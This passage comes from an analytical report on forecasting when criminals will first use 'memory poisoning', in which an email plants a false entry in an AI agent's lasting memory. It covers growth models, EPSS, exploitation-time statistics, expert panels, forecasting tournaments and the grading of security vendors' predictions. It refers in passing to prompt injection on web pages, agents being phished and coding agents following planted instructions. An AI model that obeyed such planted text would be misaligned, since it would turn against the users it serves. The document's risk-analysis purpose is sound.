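The dates also depend on Google's unpublished counts. If the rise was from 25 independent cases to 33, the underlying change could plausibly be between a fall of about 20% and a rise of about 120%. A tenfold increase would take less than nine months at the top of that range and would never happen at the bottom. If the counts were 2,500 and 3,300, a tenfold increase would plausibly take between 21 and 31 months.

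Two points cannot show what kind of curve the growth follows, even if the counts are larger. The calculation above assumes exponential growth, in which the count rises by a fixed percentage each period. The same two points fit a straight line that adds the same number of cases every three months. On that line, a tenfold increase from the February level would take more than nine years.

Even if growth is exponential at first, it has to slow down eventually, because there are only so many attackers and so many pages worth planting text on. A logistic curve describes growth towards a ceiling, $K$:

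$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \left(\frac{K}{N_0} - 1\right)e^{-rt}}$$

Here $N_0$ is the starting count and $r$ is the growth rate with no ceiling. In the table, the February count is set at 100, and $r$ corresponds to 32% growth every three months.

| Months after February 2026 | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 2,000 | Logistic, ceiling of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 132 | 130 | 125 |
| 12 | 304 | 276 | 227 |
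| 24 | 922 | 653 | 389 |
| 36 | 2,798 | 1,191 | 509 |

The three curves are so close after three months that noise in the count could easily hide the difference. By three years, the exponential is more than five times as high as the lowest curve, which never reaches 1,000. A forecaster would need a long series of counts made by the same method to tell the curves apart, and might not see the bend until growth had begun to slow.

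A tenfold increase is also hard to interpret without a starting number. If 13 attempted data thefts grew tenfold, there would be 130 on a web of billions of pages. Google expects attempts to grow in scale and sophistication "in the near future" because AI systems have become more valuable targets and attackers are automating their work, but it doesn't give a growth rate or a date.

### What EPSS predicts

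People who forecast the exploitation of individual software flaws have far more data. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS Model*, EPSS estimates the probability that someone will observe a flaw being exploited in the next 30 days, and updates that estimate daily. It covers flaws with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* explains that the first version had only 16 variables so that people could run it in a spreadsheet.

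Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced version 5 of EPSS for 15 June 2026. It scores more than 318,000 flaws, partly with a classifier that looks for published exploit code. The company tested it with a measure that is higher when a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. On the same May 2026 data, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633.

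That is a substantial improvement, though the company measured it on its own model. The improvement is in ranking, which helps a team decide which flaw to patch first. A forecast also needs the percentages to be right, and a model that gives two flaws 2% and 4% ranks them in the same order as one that gives them 20% and 40%. The company reports better calibration too, but gives no figure for it in the announcement.

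CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, has criticised how little outsiders can see of the model. It said that even members of the EPSS special interest group lacked important details of how the model makes predictions. It also pointed out that the project relied on donations of data and work, which could stop.

EPSS scores only CVEs, so it can't score a technique like memory poisoning. A forecaster could collect the scores of flaws that let attackers write to an agent's memory. If there were 20, each with a 1% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, then assuming independence, the chance that attackers would exploit at least one would be about 18%. But this estimate would leave out attacks that work without a catalogued flaw. OpenClaw did not treat prompt injection alone as something to fix, so an email like MemGhost's might never lead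 to a CVE, and criminals could use the technique every day without changing any EPSS score.

### Times from disclosure to exploitation

Another widely quoted figure is the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives Mandiant's averages as 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. The negative numbers mean that, on average, attackers began exploiting flaws before a patch was available.

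Mandiant's averages include only flaws that attackers did exploit, so they don't show that attackers will start using a new AI technique within days of its demonstration. The 2023 figure came from 138 exploited flaws, about 70% of which attackers had used before a patch existed. Flaws that nobody exploited are censored cases, which the 51% estimate for new techniques also leaves out.

Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of CVEs. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Some of these flaws may be too new to have been exploited yet, so the share could rise.

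VulnCheck also measures speed, and its results differ from Mandiant's. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, so attackers got faster by that measure. But they were less often ahead of defenders, as the share of flaws they exploited on or before publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026.

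VulnCheck and Mandiant can both be right, since they measure from different events and count different flaws. The result also depends on whether they use a mean or a median. If attackers exploit two flaws ten days after the patch and a third 41 days before it, the mean is 7 days before the patch, but the median is 10 days after it. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* adds that first-exploitation dates are often secret, or known only to the month or quarter.

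Suppose attackers eventually exploit 1.4% of new flaws, and half of those within 80 days. The chance that they exploit a randomly chosen new flaw within 80 days is then 0.7%, not 50%. Nobody knows what percentage of new attack techniques attackers eventually use.

Faster attacks on software do not necessarily come from AI or carry over to AI targets. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributes most successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. VulnCheck lists AI gateways and agents among the products that attackers have exploited, but exploiting an ordinary software flaw in an AI product is a different attack from planting a false memory in it.

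### Breaking an attack into steps

When there are too few complete cases of an attack to count, a forecaster can estimate its parts and combine the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine scenarios, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small firms and espionage by the most capable states. In these scenarios attackers use AI rather than target it, so the results don't apply to memory poisoning, but the method could.

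Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying them gives an expected loss per year. Murray and colleagues first used mostly older incident data and expert review to estimate a baseline for a world where AI gives attackers negligible help. They then estimated how each factor would change as AI systems solved harder tasks on the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks.

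To get the chance of success, the team split an attack into steps using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers behave. It lists 14 kinds of goal, such as getting in, moving through the network and taking data out. The team kept only those whose failure would stop the whole attack. For each step, experts estimated the chance of success given that the previous one had succeeded, and the model multiplied the results. Where attackers could try two independent methods and needed only one to work, the model used

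$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B)$$

Two methods that each work half the time therefore give a 75% chance.

The experts also gave their highest and lowest plausible values, and the model turned each set of answers into a probability distribution. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the minimum, $m$ the most likely value and $b$ the maximum. If an expert thinks 20 attackers most likely but anything from 10 to 100 possible, the mean is about 32. Someone who multiplied only the most likely values would miss the effect of that long upper tail.

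A computer then draws a value for every factor, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. This is called Monte Carlo simulation, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Murray and colleagues took all the values in each draw from one expert, because an expert who is optimistic about one step tends to be optimistic about the rest. Averaging the experts at each step would lose this pattern and change the result. Suppose one expert gives each of four steps a 90% chance and another gives each 50%. Their overall probabilities are 66% and 6%, which average 36%. Averaging the experts first would give each step a 70% chance, for an overall probability of only 24%.

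In the model, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. But Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and say the results are not a forecast. Experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. The model also treats every step as a complete success or failure, and neither benchmark tests skills such as deceiving people.

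For memory poisoning, a similar model might multiply the number of criminals who try it, the attempts each makes in a year, and the chance that someone documents any given attempt. Five criminals sending 1,000 emails each, with a one in 10,000 chance that each email is documented, would produce 0.5 documented attempts a year. Nobody has good data on any of the three inputs. If each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 1,000. A simulation would usually give a narrower range, about a factor of 50 in either direction, because three independent errors seldom all point the same way. Estimates based on past cases and growth rates are crude, but at least some of their inputs come from observation.

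### A forecast for memory poisoning

To combine past cases with growth, a forecaster can take a starting hazard rate from a reference class and let it rise over time. If the rate starts at $h_0$ and grows continuously at rate $g$ a year, then

$$P(t) = 1 - \exp\left(-h_0\,\frac{e^{gt} - 1}{g}\right)$$

The criterion has to match the event in the table of past techniques. The question is whether someone will publish evidence by a given date that an attacker tried to plant an entry in an AI agent's lasting memory for theft, fraud, spying or sabotage. Advertising, research and malicious skills don't count, though a broader definition of memory might include malicious skills. The forecast starts on 1 October 2026 and assumes no such evidence existed by then.

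| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | All seven techniques | Attacks on AI agents | Attacks on AI agents, plus dependency confusion |
| Starting rate per year | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Growth every three months | None | 15% | 32% |
| By 31 January 2027 | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| By 30 September 2027 | 6% | 24% | 52% |
| By 31 December 2027 | 7% | 31% | 66% |

In the middle column, growth of 15% every three months makes $g$ about 0.56 a year. By the end of September 2027, the rate has risen from 0.20 to about 0.36 and the accumulated hazard is 0.27, which gives a probability of 24%. The low column has no growth, so the simpler formula with a constant rate applies.

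The boldest assumption is in the growth figures, which have criminals' interest in memory poisoning growing as fast as malicious text on web pages, or about half as fast. The two may have little to do with each other. The starting rates are also weak because web crawls don't reach private inboxes, so attempts at memory poisoning may take longer to discover than indirect prompt injections did.

The choice of reference class still matters more than growth. At 15% growth, the probability for September 2027 ranges from 8% to 41% across the three classes. For attacks on AI agents, it rises from 18% without growth to 31% with 32% growth. Smaller choices also affect the estimate. For example, adding the first nine months of 2026 would lower the middle starting rate from 0.20 to 0.16 if those months were quiet for both memory poisoning and tool poisoning.

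A forecaster who needs one number for each date can take a weighted average of the columns. Giving the middle column half the weight and the other two a quarter each produces about 8% by the end of January, 26% by the end of September and 34% by the end of December. The weights are a judgement, and someone who thinks memory poisoning is more like dependency confusion than Rowhammer would put more weight on the high column.

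These probabilities are for a first documented attempt, not wide use. The invented forecast for the team with the email assistant gave a 30% chance that, by the end of 2027, at least 5% of organisations with such agents would have found an entry planted by email. Leaving promotional emails aside, that could hardly happen without a documented criminal attempt, which has only a 34% chance by the same date. Together, these figures imply an almost 90% chance that, if a criminal attempt is documented by the end of 2027, the attack will also have reached 5% of these organisations by then. The history of indirect prompt injection does not support such confidence, since the attempts at theft that researchers found nearly three years after its demonstration were still few and crude. A forecaster who accepts the 34% should therefore put the chance of reaching 5% of organisations far below 30%.

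## Using expert judgement and forecasting tournaments

The forecast for memory poisoning already depends on judgement, because someone had to pick the reference classes and decide how to weight them. Asking several people with different knowledge can improve those choices. It also shows how much the forecast depends on who makes it.

Expert judgement matters most when there are few past cases. The middle starting rate, for instance, came from a single transition, the first malicious use of indirect prompt injection. Judgement also helps because conditions can change faster than the counts do. An assistant that only reads mail this year may pay invoices next year, which would give attackers more reason to poison its memory. Experts may also know relevant facts that aren't in any dataset. An investigator may have worked on a theft that the victim never made public, or a product manager may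 know that her company's assistant will soon ask for confirmation before it saves anything from an email. A panel would probably add much less to a forecast about an ordinary software flaw, since EPSS already supplies one.

### Collecting and combining estimates

Suppose the team with the email assistant asks five people how likely it is that, by 30 September 2027, someone will publish evidence of a criminal attempt at memory poisoning. The weighted average of the three columns gave 26%.

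Each person first writes down an estimate and their reasons without seeing anyone else's, because the first number spoken in a meeting tends to pull the others towards it. The organiser should hold back the 26% until the second round for the same reason. Everyone then reads all the estimates and reasons, ideally without names so that nobody defers to the boss, and revises their own estimate in private. The organiser combines the numbers only after these revisions. Researchers call this kind of procedure the Delphi method.

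Say the first estimates are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 80%. Their mean is 30%, which is higher than four of the five people think. The median, the middle value, is 20%. A third method averages the odds instead of the probabilities:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The table shows how each method reacts when one person changes their answer.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | From averaged odds |
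|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 80% | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| 0.1%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 80% | 28% | 20% | 12% |

One very high answer moves the mean by ten points. One answer close to zero hardly affects the mean but more than halves the result from averaged odds, so averaging odds works only if people who write 0.1% mean it. Neither answer changes the median, so it is a safe default for a small panel.

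But the median also discounts an extreme answer when it is right, so the organiser should ask the forecaster who gave 80% for her reason. She may have counted the promotional links, which the question excludes. If she rereads the question and drops to 20%, the mean becomes 18% and the median stays at 20%. Or she may investigate break-ins and have seen a case that the victim plans to publish. If the others read this and go up to 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, and she comes down to 70% because the victim may change its mind, the mean is 40% and the median 35%. If the organiser had discarded the 80% as an outlier, the group would have missed its best information.

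If five people have all read the same vendor's report, their opinions aren't independent, and they may agree only because they share a source. It helps to invite people from different jobs.

A single question won't show whether a panel forecasts well. *Previous Forecasts*, a record of small security panels, includes a panel that gave a 1.64% chance, or about one every five years, that someone would discover a critical Chromium exploit in the wild in September 2018. Chromium is the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. Nobody discovered one that month, but that would probably have been the result even if the true chance had been 10%.

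### What a public tournament achieved

The White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament had far more questions. It ran from March 2022 to June 2023 on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, with a prize pool of $2,500. Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck (2023) describe the results in *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament*. They write from the organisers' side, and Beck works for Metaculus. The participants were ordinary users of the site, and around 35% of the early ones were new to it.

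The 43 questions covered subjects such as ransomware, legislation and attacks linked to the war in Ukraine. Six ended without a clear answer. Of the 31 settled yes-or-no questions, 30 ended in "no". The one "yes" was on whether the US would accuse Russia of a disinformation campaign aimed at the 2022 midterm elections. Another question had a numerical answer that fell outside the permitted range, so Metaculus scored it as a yes-or-no question too, bringing the number scored that way to 32.

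Metaculus used a logarithmic score, which for these questions works out as

$$S = 1 + \log_2 p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 1. Giving 10% to something that then happens scores about −2.3. The community's median forecast averaged 0.43 on the 32 questions, compared with 0.29 on about 1,500 other Metaculus questions.

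The improvement of about 50% that Brooks and colleagues report is smaller than it sounds. A forecaster who gave 61% to the right answer every time would score 0.29, and one who gave 67% would score 0.43, which is about 50% higher. Metaculus also has a weighted forecast that gives more influence to people with good records. It did better, scoring 0.64 against 0.33 for the usual Metaculus forecast.

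Easier questions could explain all of this. Answering 30% to each of the 31 questions, without reading them, would have earned an average score of about 0.45. Answering 10% to each would have averaged about 0.75 and beaten both Metaculus forecasts. On a set of questions with as many "yes" answers as "no", no flat forecast can score above zero. The community was on the right side of 50% in 28 of the 31 cases, but saying "no" every time would have been right in 30, though nobody knew beforehand that the answers would be so one-sided. Brooks and colleagues suggest that the many rare, dramatic events on the list may account for the high accuracy.

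The tournament is therefore weak evidence that crowds are good at forecasting cyberattacks, and better evidence that dramatic events with a deadline about a year away usually don't happen, even when they have happened once before. The crowd did worse on questions that asked for a number or a date, which are closer to a threat timeline. It averaged 0.70 on five of them, compared with 1.44 for Metaculus as a whole on a different scale. Five questions are too few to conclude much from, and these may have been unusually hard.

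Missing data was another problem. Several questions had no answer because a security company stopped publishing the statistic they depended on. Six of the 43 questions, or 14%, went unanswered (the article gives 18%), compared with about 8% elsewhere on Metaculus.

A team choosing its own panel could invite both security specialists and people with a record of good forecasts. In the tournament, experienced Metaculus users seemed to do better than new ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared subject experts with superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither result is about attacks on AI, but they give no reason to leave either group out.

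### Recent questions about AI attacks

Forecasters have since taken up questions about AI, though mostly about attacks that use it. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed, opened the question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption*. The disruption had to affect critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The unusually detailed rules listed 19 countries, the kinds of organisation whose attribution would count and examples of sufficient disruption, such as a two-hour outage. The final forecast from 67 people was 4%, and the answer was "no".

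The 4% makes the crowd look more accurate than it was. About five months before the deadline, its forecast was 15%, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. If the risk stays constant, 15% over five months implies about 3% for the last month, so forecasters could have come down to 4% simply because less time remained. The 15% forecast was the one that came early enough to use in planning defences.

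A play-money market had a question closer to memory poisoning, *Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack* (2025). Traders bet on whether an agent that operates a computer for its user would be scammed in 2025, and at one point the price implied a probability of 86%. The author had to add that handing over a password or losing money would count, but opening a phishing link and spotting the fraud in time would not. One scammed agent anywhere was enough for a yes, so the high probability is unsurprising and is little evidence of how common such scams were.

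*ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* recorded which threats AI security researchers expected. Eleven people, including Nicholas Carlini and Edoardo Debenedetti, expected coding agents to follow planted instructions and deploy vulnerable code. Eleven also expected attackers to steal data, for example through an email agent. These counts show which threats experts take seriously but don't measure how likely each threat is.

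 None of these questions is about false memories, so the team would have to write its own.

### Probability words in a government assessment

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It expresses probabilities in words, each with a fixed range. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), the government's guidance, gives the scale:

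| Term | Approximate range |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The guidance recommends words over numbers because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. Analysts can also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how sound the basis for the judgement is.

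The scale is coarse for planning. The memory poisoning forecasts of 26% by the end of September 2027 and 34% by the end of December would both be "unlikely", and the 8% forecast for January falls between two terms. Readers may also not know which range a term covers when someone quotes the word alone.

A larger difficulty is that outsiders can't settle many of the NCSC's judgements, however clear the probability.

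| Judgement | Term | Can an outsider settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, so threats become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Not without a measure of frequency and intensity |
| Attackers will exploit AI systems connected to company systems | Almost certain | Yes, but a single case might be enough |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | No, "more vulnerable" has no measure and the condition may not hold |
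| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Only after defining "fully" and "advanced" |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | Yes, almost inevitably as "no" |

The second judgement matters most for attacks on AI, and the NCSC names indirect prompt injection as one of the methods. The malicious web pages that Google and Unit 42 found may already have settled that judgement if attempts count, but they haven't if only successes count.

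Forecasting questions need clear definitions so that judges can agree on the outcome. The background to the RAND question mentions an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI did about 80–90% of the work. That campaign wasn't "fully automated", but judges could disagree about one in which people only chose the target. They could also disagree about whether "to 2027" includes that year.

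The NCSC also judges that AI will almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. Mandiant's and VulnCheck's averages have both fallen, which is consistent with this, but neither shows that AI was the cause. VulnCheck's median was also still 80 days, whereas the NCSC wrote that the gap had already shrunk to days.

### Asking the same question every year

Finding out whether experts are changing their minds requires asking them again in the same words. Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation, has published an annual survey on when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, within 24 hours. Experts estimate the probability that this will happen within the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years.

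In Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024), experts choose from seven unequal probability ranges. The lowest is under 1% and the middle one runs from 30% to 70%. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani then calculate two averages, one with every answer at the bottom of its range and one with every answer at the top. In 2024, the averages for the next ten years were 19% and 34% among 32 experts. In Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, which surveyed 26 experts, they were 28% and 49% for ten years and 51% and 70% for fifteen.

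Part of the rise comes from the passage of time, because "the next ten years" ends a year later in each survey. In 2024 the low average was 19% for ten years and 39% for fifteen, a difference of about four points per extra year. Experts whose views hadn't changed would therefore have raised the ten-year figure to about 23% in 2025. The other five points need a different explanation. A team that repeats its survey can avoid this problem by asking about fixed calendar dates.

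Changes in the panel may explain some of the rise. Ivezic (2026), in a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, argues that with so few experts and such wide ranges, two or three people could produce a dramatic change. He sells related services, and he gives the low average for 2024 as 14% instead of 19%. He also somewhat overstates his point. An expert who moves from the 5–30% range to the 30–70% range raises the top of their estimate by 40 points, but the high average of a 26-person panel by only about 1.5. Three such moves would explain less than five points of the 15-point rise. Replacing several sceptics with optimists could raise the average much more, so the best check is to compare only people who answered both surveys. Mosca and Piani did this in 2024, when 14 people had taken part every year.

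Asking about several dates also lets experts say that something may never happen. One respondent in 2024 wouldn't go above 50% for any date, because the respondent expected that after 20 to 25 years researchers would either have succeeded or have found what was stopping them. A panel on memory poisoning should be able to answer in the same way, since attackers never adopt some techniques.

### Capability and adoption are separate forecasts

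Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI itself would improve. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

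The size of the miss is less certain than its direction. A reader pointed out in a comment below the article that 33% was five problems out of 15. With so few problems, a model's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

Moving every forecast about attackers forward by the same amount would be a mistake. A single company can break a benchmark record by releasing a better model, but memory poisoning can spread only if companies deploy suitable agents and criminals find it worthwhile. If the main obstacle is that few agents can send money, a model that writes better poisoned emails won't remove it. Progress can also help defenders, as MemGhost's lower success rate on the newer Sonnet model suggests.

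The institute's panel separated the two questions in a survey of May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects losses to more than double, to $46 billion in 2031. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people by 2030, the forecast is $70 billion, about half as much again. These forecasts cover all reported cybercrime, so they can't give a date for one technique. The experts may be wrong about harm as well, and only questions about harm or adoption can show whether they are.

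### AI models as forecasters

AI models can also make forecasts, but there is little evidence that they do it well in security. KU Explorer's *Strategic AI predicts cyberattacks long before the strike* (2025), a university's account of its own research, describes a model that used older data to forecast three years of attack volumes to within 10% of the real figures. Researchers ran this test after the events, which makes it easier for later information to leak into a model. For types of attack whose volume changes slowly, repeating the last known figure might have done nearly as well. Memory poisoning has no comparable record of past attack volumes on which to train a model.

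Tests on questions that are still open avoid the leak. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters scored higher than AI systems in four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the four gaps could have been due to chance. On ForecastBench, which also uses open questions, AI systems were beginning to close the gap with superforecasters by July 2026, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), a company blog post. ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy, according to Epoch AI, so a good score is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting attacks on agents.

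The team could still give a model the question and treat its answer as a sixth estimate. Running the same model five times wouldn't produce five independent estimates, because every run has the same training. The organiser should check any incidents the model cites before the panel reads its reasons, since a single made-up theft could shift everyone's estimates.

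## Scoring past security predictions

Before relying on a forecast from a panel, an AI model or a security company, a team should check how the same source's earlier forecasts turned out. Some predictions were almost certain to come true, so a fair score has to account for how hard the questions were and how confident the forecaster was, as well as the number of correct predictions.

### Calibration and the Brier score

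A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check this, someone can count how many of the forecaster's roughly 70% predictions came true. If 14 out of 20 did, the calibration looks good. But with only 20 forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 11 or fewer come true about one time in nine.

Calibration also doesn't measure whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose five out of ten predicted attacks happen. A forecaster who gave all ten a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone decide which attacks to prepare for. A second forecaster gave 80% to five of the attacks, four of which happened, and 20% to the other five, one of which happened. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated, and their forecasts are much more useful.

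The Brier score captures both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $p_i$ is the probability given to prediction $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it came true and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The forecaster who always said 50% scores 0.25, and the one who said 80% and 20% scores 0.16.

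The forecast for memory poisoning can be scored the same way. It gave an 8% chance of a documented criminal attempt by the end of January 2027, 26% by the end of September and 34% by the end of December. If the first evidence appears in November 2027, the squared errors are about 0.006, 0.068 and 0.436, for an average of 0.17. If none appears by the end of 2027, the average is about 0.06. The three scores are closer to one test than three, because a single event decides all of them.

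### Ten hits and a negative score

A Brier score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is a baseline, a simple forecast that requires no special knowledge, and the result is called the skill score:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{BS}{BS_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and anything below 0 is worse.

Suppose a company predicts that ten existing trends will continue. Ransomware will still be a major threat, for example, and phishing emails will become more convincing. It gives each prediction a 90% chance, and all ten come true. Its Brier score is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. But similar trends have continued 95% of the time in earlier years, so the baseline gives each one 95% and scores $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The company's skill is

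$$1 - \frac{0.01}{0.0025} = -3$$

The company could truthfully advertise ten hits out of ten, yet someone who knew only how often trends continue would have done better.

The skill score of −3 makes the company look worse than it is, because the two Brier scores differ by only 0.0075. If one of the ten trends had stopped, the company would have scored 0.09 and the baseline 0.0925, for a skill of about 0.03. Ten predictions of this kind are too few to show whether the company is a good forecaster. The baseline also has to be fixed in advance, because a critic who chose a baseline of 99% after seeing all ten predictions come true could lower the company's skill to −99.

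### How companies grade themselves

Security companies rarely give probabilities, so outsiders can't calculate Brier scores for them, but many publish reviews of their own predictions. Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity in 2026* (2026) and Fidelis Security (2026) reviewed the companies' 2026 predictions around the middle of the year. Manky (2026) summarised a later review by the security vendor Fortinet. *Falsches Update könnte riesigen IT-Ausfall auslösen* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, reported the results of a review by TrendAI, Trend Micro's corporate security business.

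Some older reviews provide a comparison. The analyst firm Forrester graded its predictions for 2016 in Forrester (2016) and for 2020 in *Reflections On 2020*. A forecaster at Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay people to find software flaws, scored his own predictions for 2025. The table describes the predictions as these reviews and summaries present them.

| Review | Date | Number | Probability | Who graded | Marked wrong |
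|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | Year | None | None | A colleague of the forecaster | None |
| Fidelis Security, 2026 | Year | No threshold | None | The company | None of six |
| Fortinet, 2026 | Year | None | None | Head of its threat intelligence team | None mentioned |
| TrendAI, 2026 | Year | None reported | None reported | The company | Two of twelve |
| Forrester, 2016 | Year | In two of five | None | The company | None, lowest grade B− |
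| Forrester, 2020 | Year | In three of five | None | The company | One "too early" |
| Bugcrowd, 2025 | Year, or ten years | None | "Likely" in one | The forecaster | None, one partly right |

The two mid-year reviews recorded no failures partly because of their timing. A prediction for the whole year can come true by June, but it can rarely be proved wrong before December.

Haider Pasha of Palo Alto Networks reviewed predictions by his colleague Wendi Whitmore. He promised to say which hadn't come true, but marked none of them wrong. He says the predictions were furthest off on data poisoning, but only because the problem was even worse than the company had expected. He also reports that companies now have 109 machine identities, such as accounts for software and agents, for every human one. The ratio was 82 when the predictions came out, but the company hadn't forecast how it would change.

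末岡 (2026) reports in *2026年のテック業界はどうなる？*, a round-up of forecasts, that Palo Alto Networks had also predicted that defenders would take the initiative in 2026. Pasha does not grade that prediction, but he writes that the sudden changes in the first half of the year left many trying to catch up, and that attackers will erode the defenders' advantage within months.

Fidelis Security marked three of its six themes "confirmed", one "accelerating" and two "emerging". Some of the evidence predates the forecast period, so it can't confirm the predictions. For the prediction that AI would increase losses from fraudulent business emails, Fidelis cites the FBI's figures for 2025, the year before the period began. Its figures on ransomware in industry are also from 2025.

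Another prediction was that ransomware gangs would increasingly steal data without encrypting it. Fidelis Security's evidence is from the right year, but it is a count of the victims that gangs listed on their websites, which doesn't show how many had their data encrypted. That count also fell from 2,302 in the first quarter of 2025 to 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026, although a different count had 2026 on course to exceed 2025 by about 18.5%.

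To its credit, the company names two important developments it had not predicted: attacks on the software behind AI systems and the mass theft of passwords from Fortinet firewalls. Scoring only the listed predictions would leave out both.

According to BusinessWorld's *Autonomous AI systems to drive cyberattacks in 2026, says Fortinet report* (2025), Fortinet originally warned that autonomous AI systems might break into networks, steal data and deploy ransomware without human oversight. Manky writes that events in 2026 supported the company's assessment, but he describes that assessment more modestly, as greater automation and specialisation among criminals. He also says that progress on individual tasks doesn't yet show that a fully autonomous attack can work reliably in unfamiliar environments. The broader prediction therefore gets credit, but the original warning about attacks without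 human oversight remains unproven.

Earlier in the year, Fortinet had claimed some success for its 2026 predictions. DigiWorld's *Surge in AI-enabled cybercrime* describes a Fortinet threat report in which the best criminal groups operate as semi-autonomous businesses, as those predictions "projected". But according to IT-Online, the report covers trends from 2025, so it isn't evidence of what happened in 2026.

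TrendAI was more willing to admit failure. According to Heute, it judged that four of its twelve forecasts for 2026 had come true fully, six partly and two not at all. Its hit rate is 83% if partial successes count and 33% if they don't. If it had given every forecast a 90% chance, its Brier score would be 0.14 with partial successes counted and 0.54 without them. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25.

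Forrester's predictions were more specific, but it graded them loosely. It predicted that two chief executives would lose their jobs over a breach in 2016, and gave itself a B because the head of the Democratic National Committee and Iceland's prime minister had stepped down, though it conceded that neither was a chief executive. Three of its predictions for 2020 contained a number, but it gave no measurement for any of them. One was that deepfakes would cost businesses more than $250 million. Forrester gave it a D, which means "too early" on its scale, and reserved the F for things that didn't happen, even though a prediction about a particular year also fails if it is too early.

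The forecaster at Bugcrowd predicted that "in 10 years" people would probably look back on the period as a defining one for cyber conflict, and he marked this "validated" after one year. He was stricter about his prediction that software makers would build in more security from the start, marking it only partly right because US government efforts had slowed.

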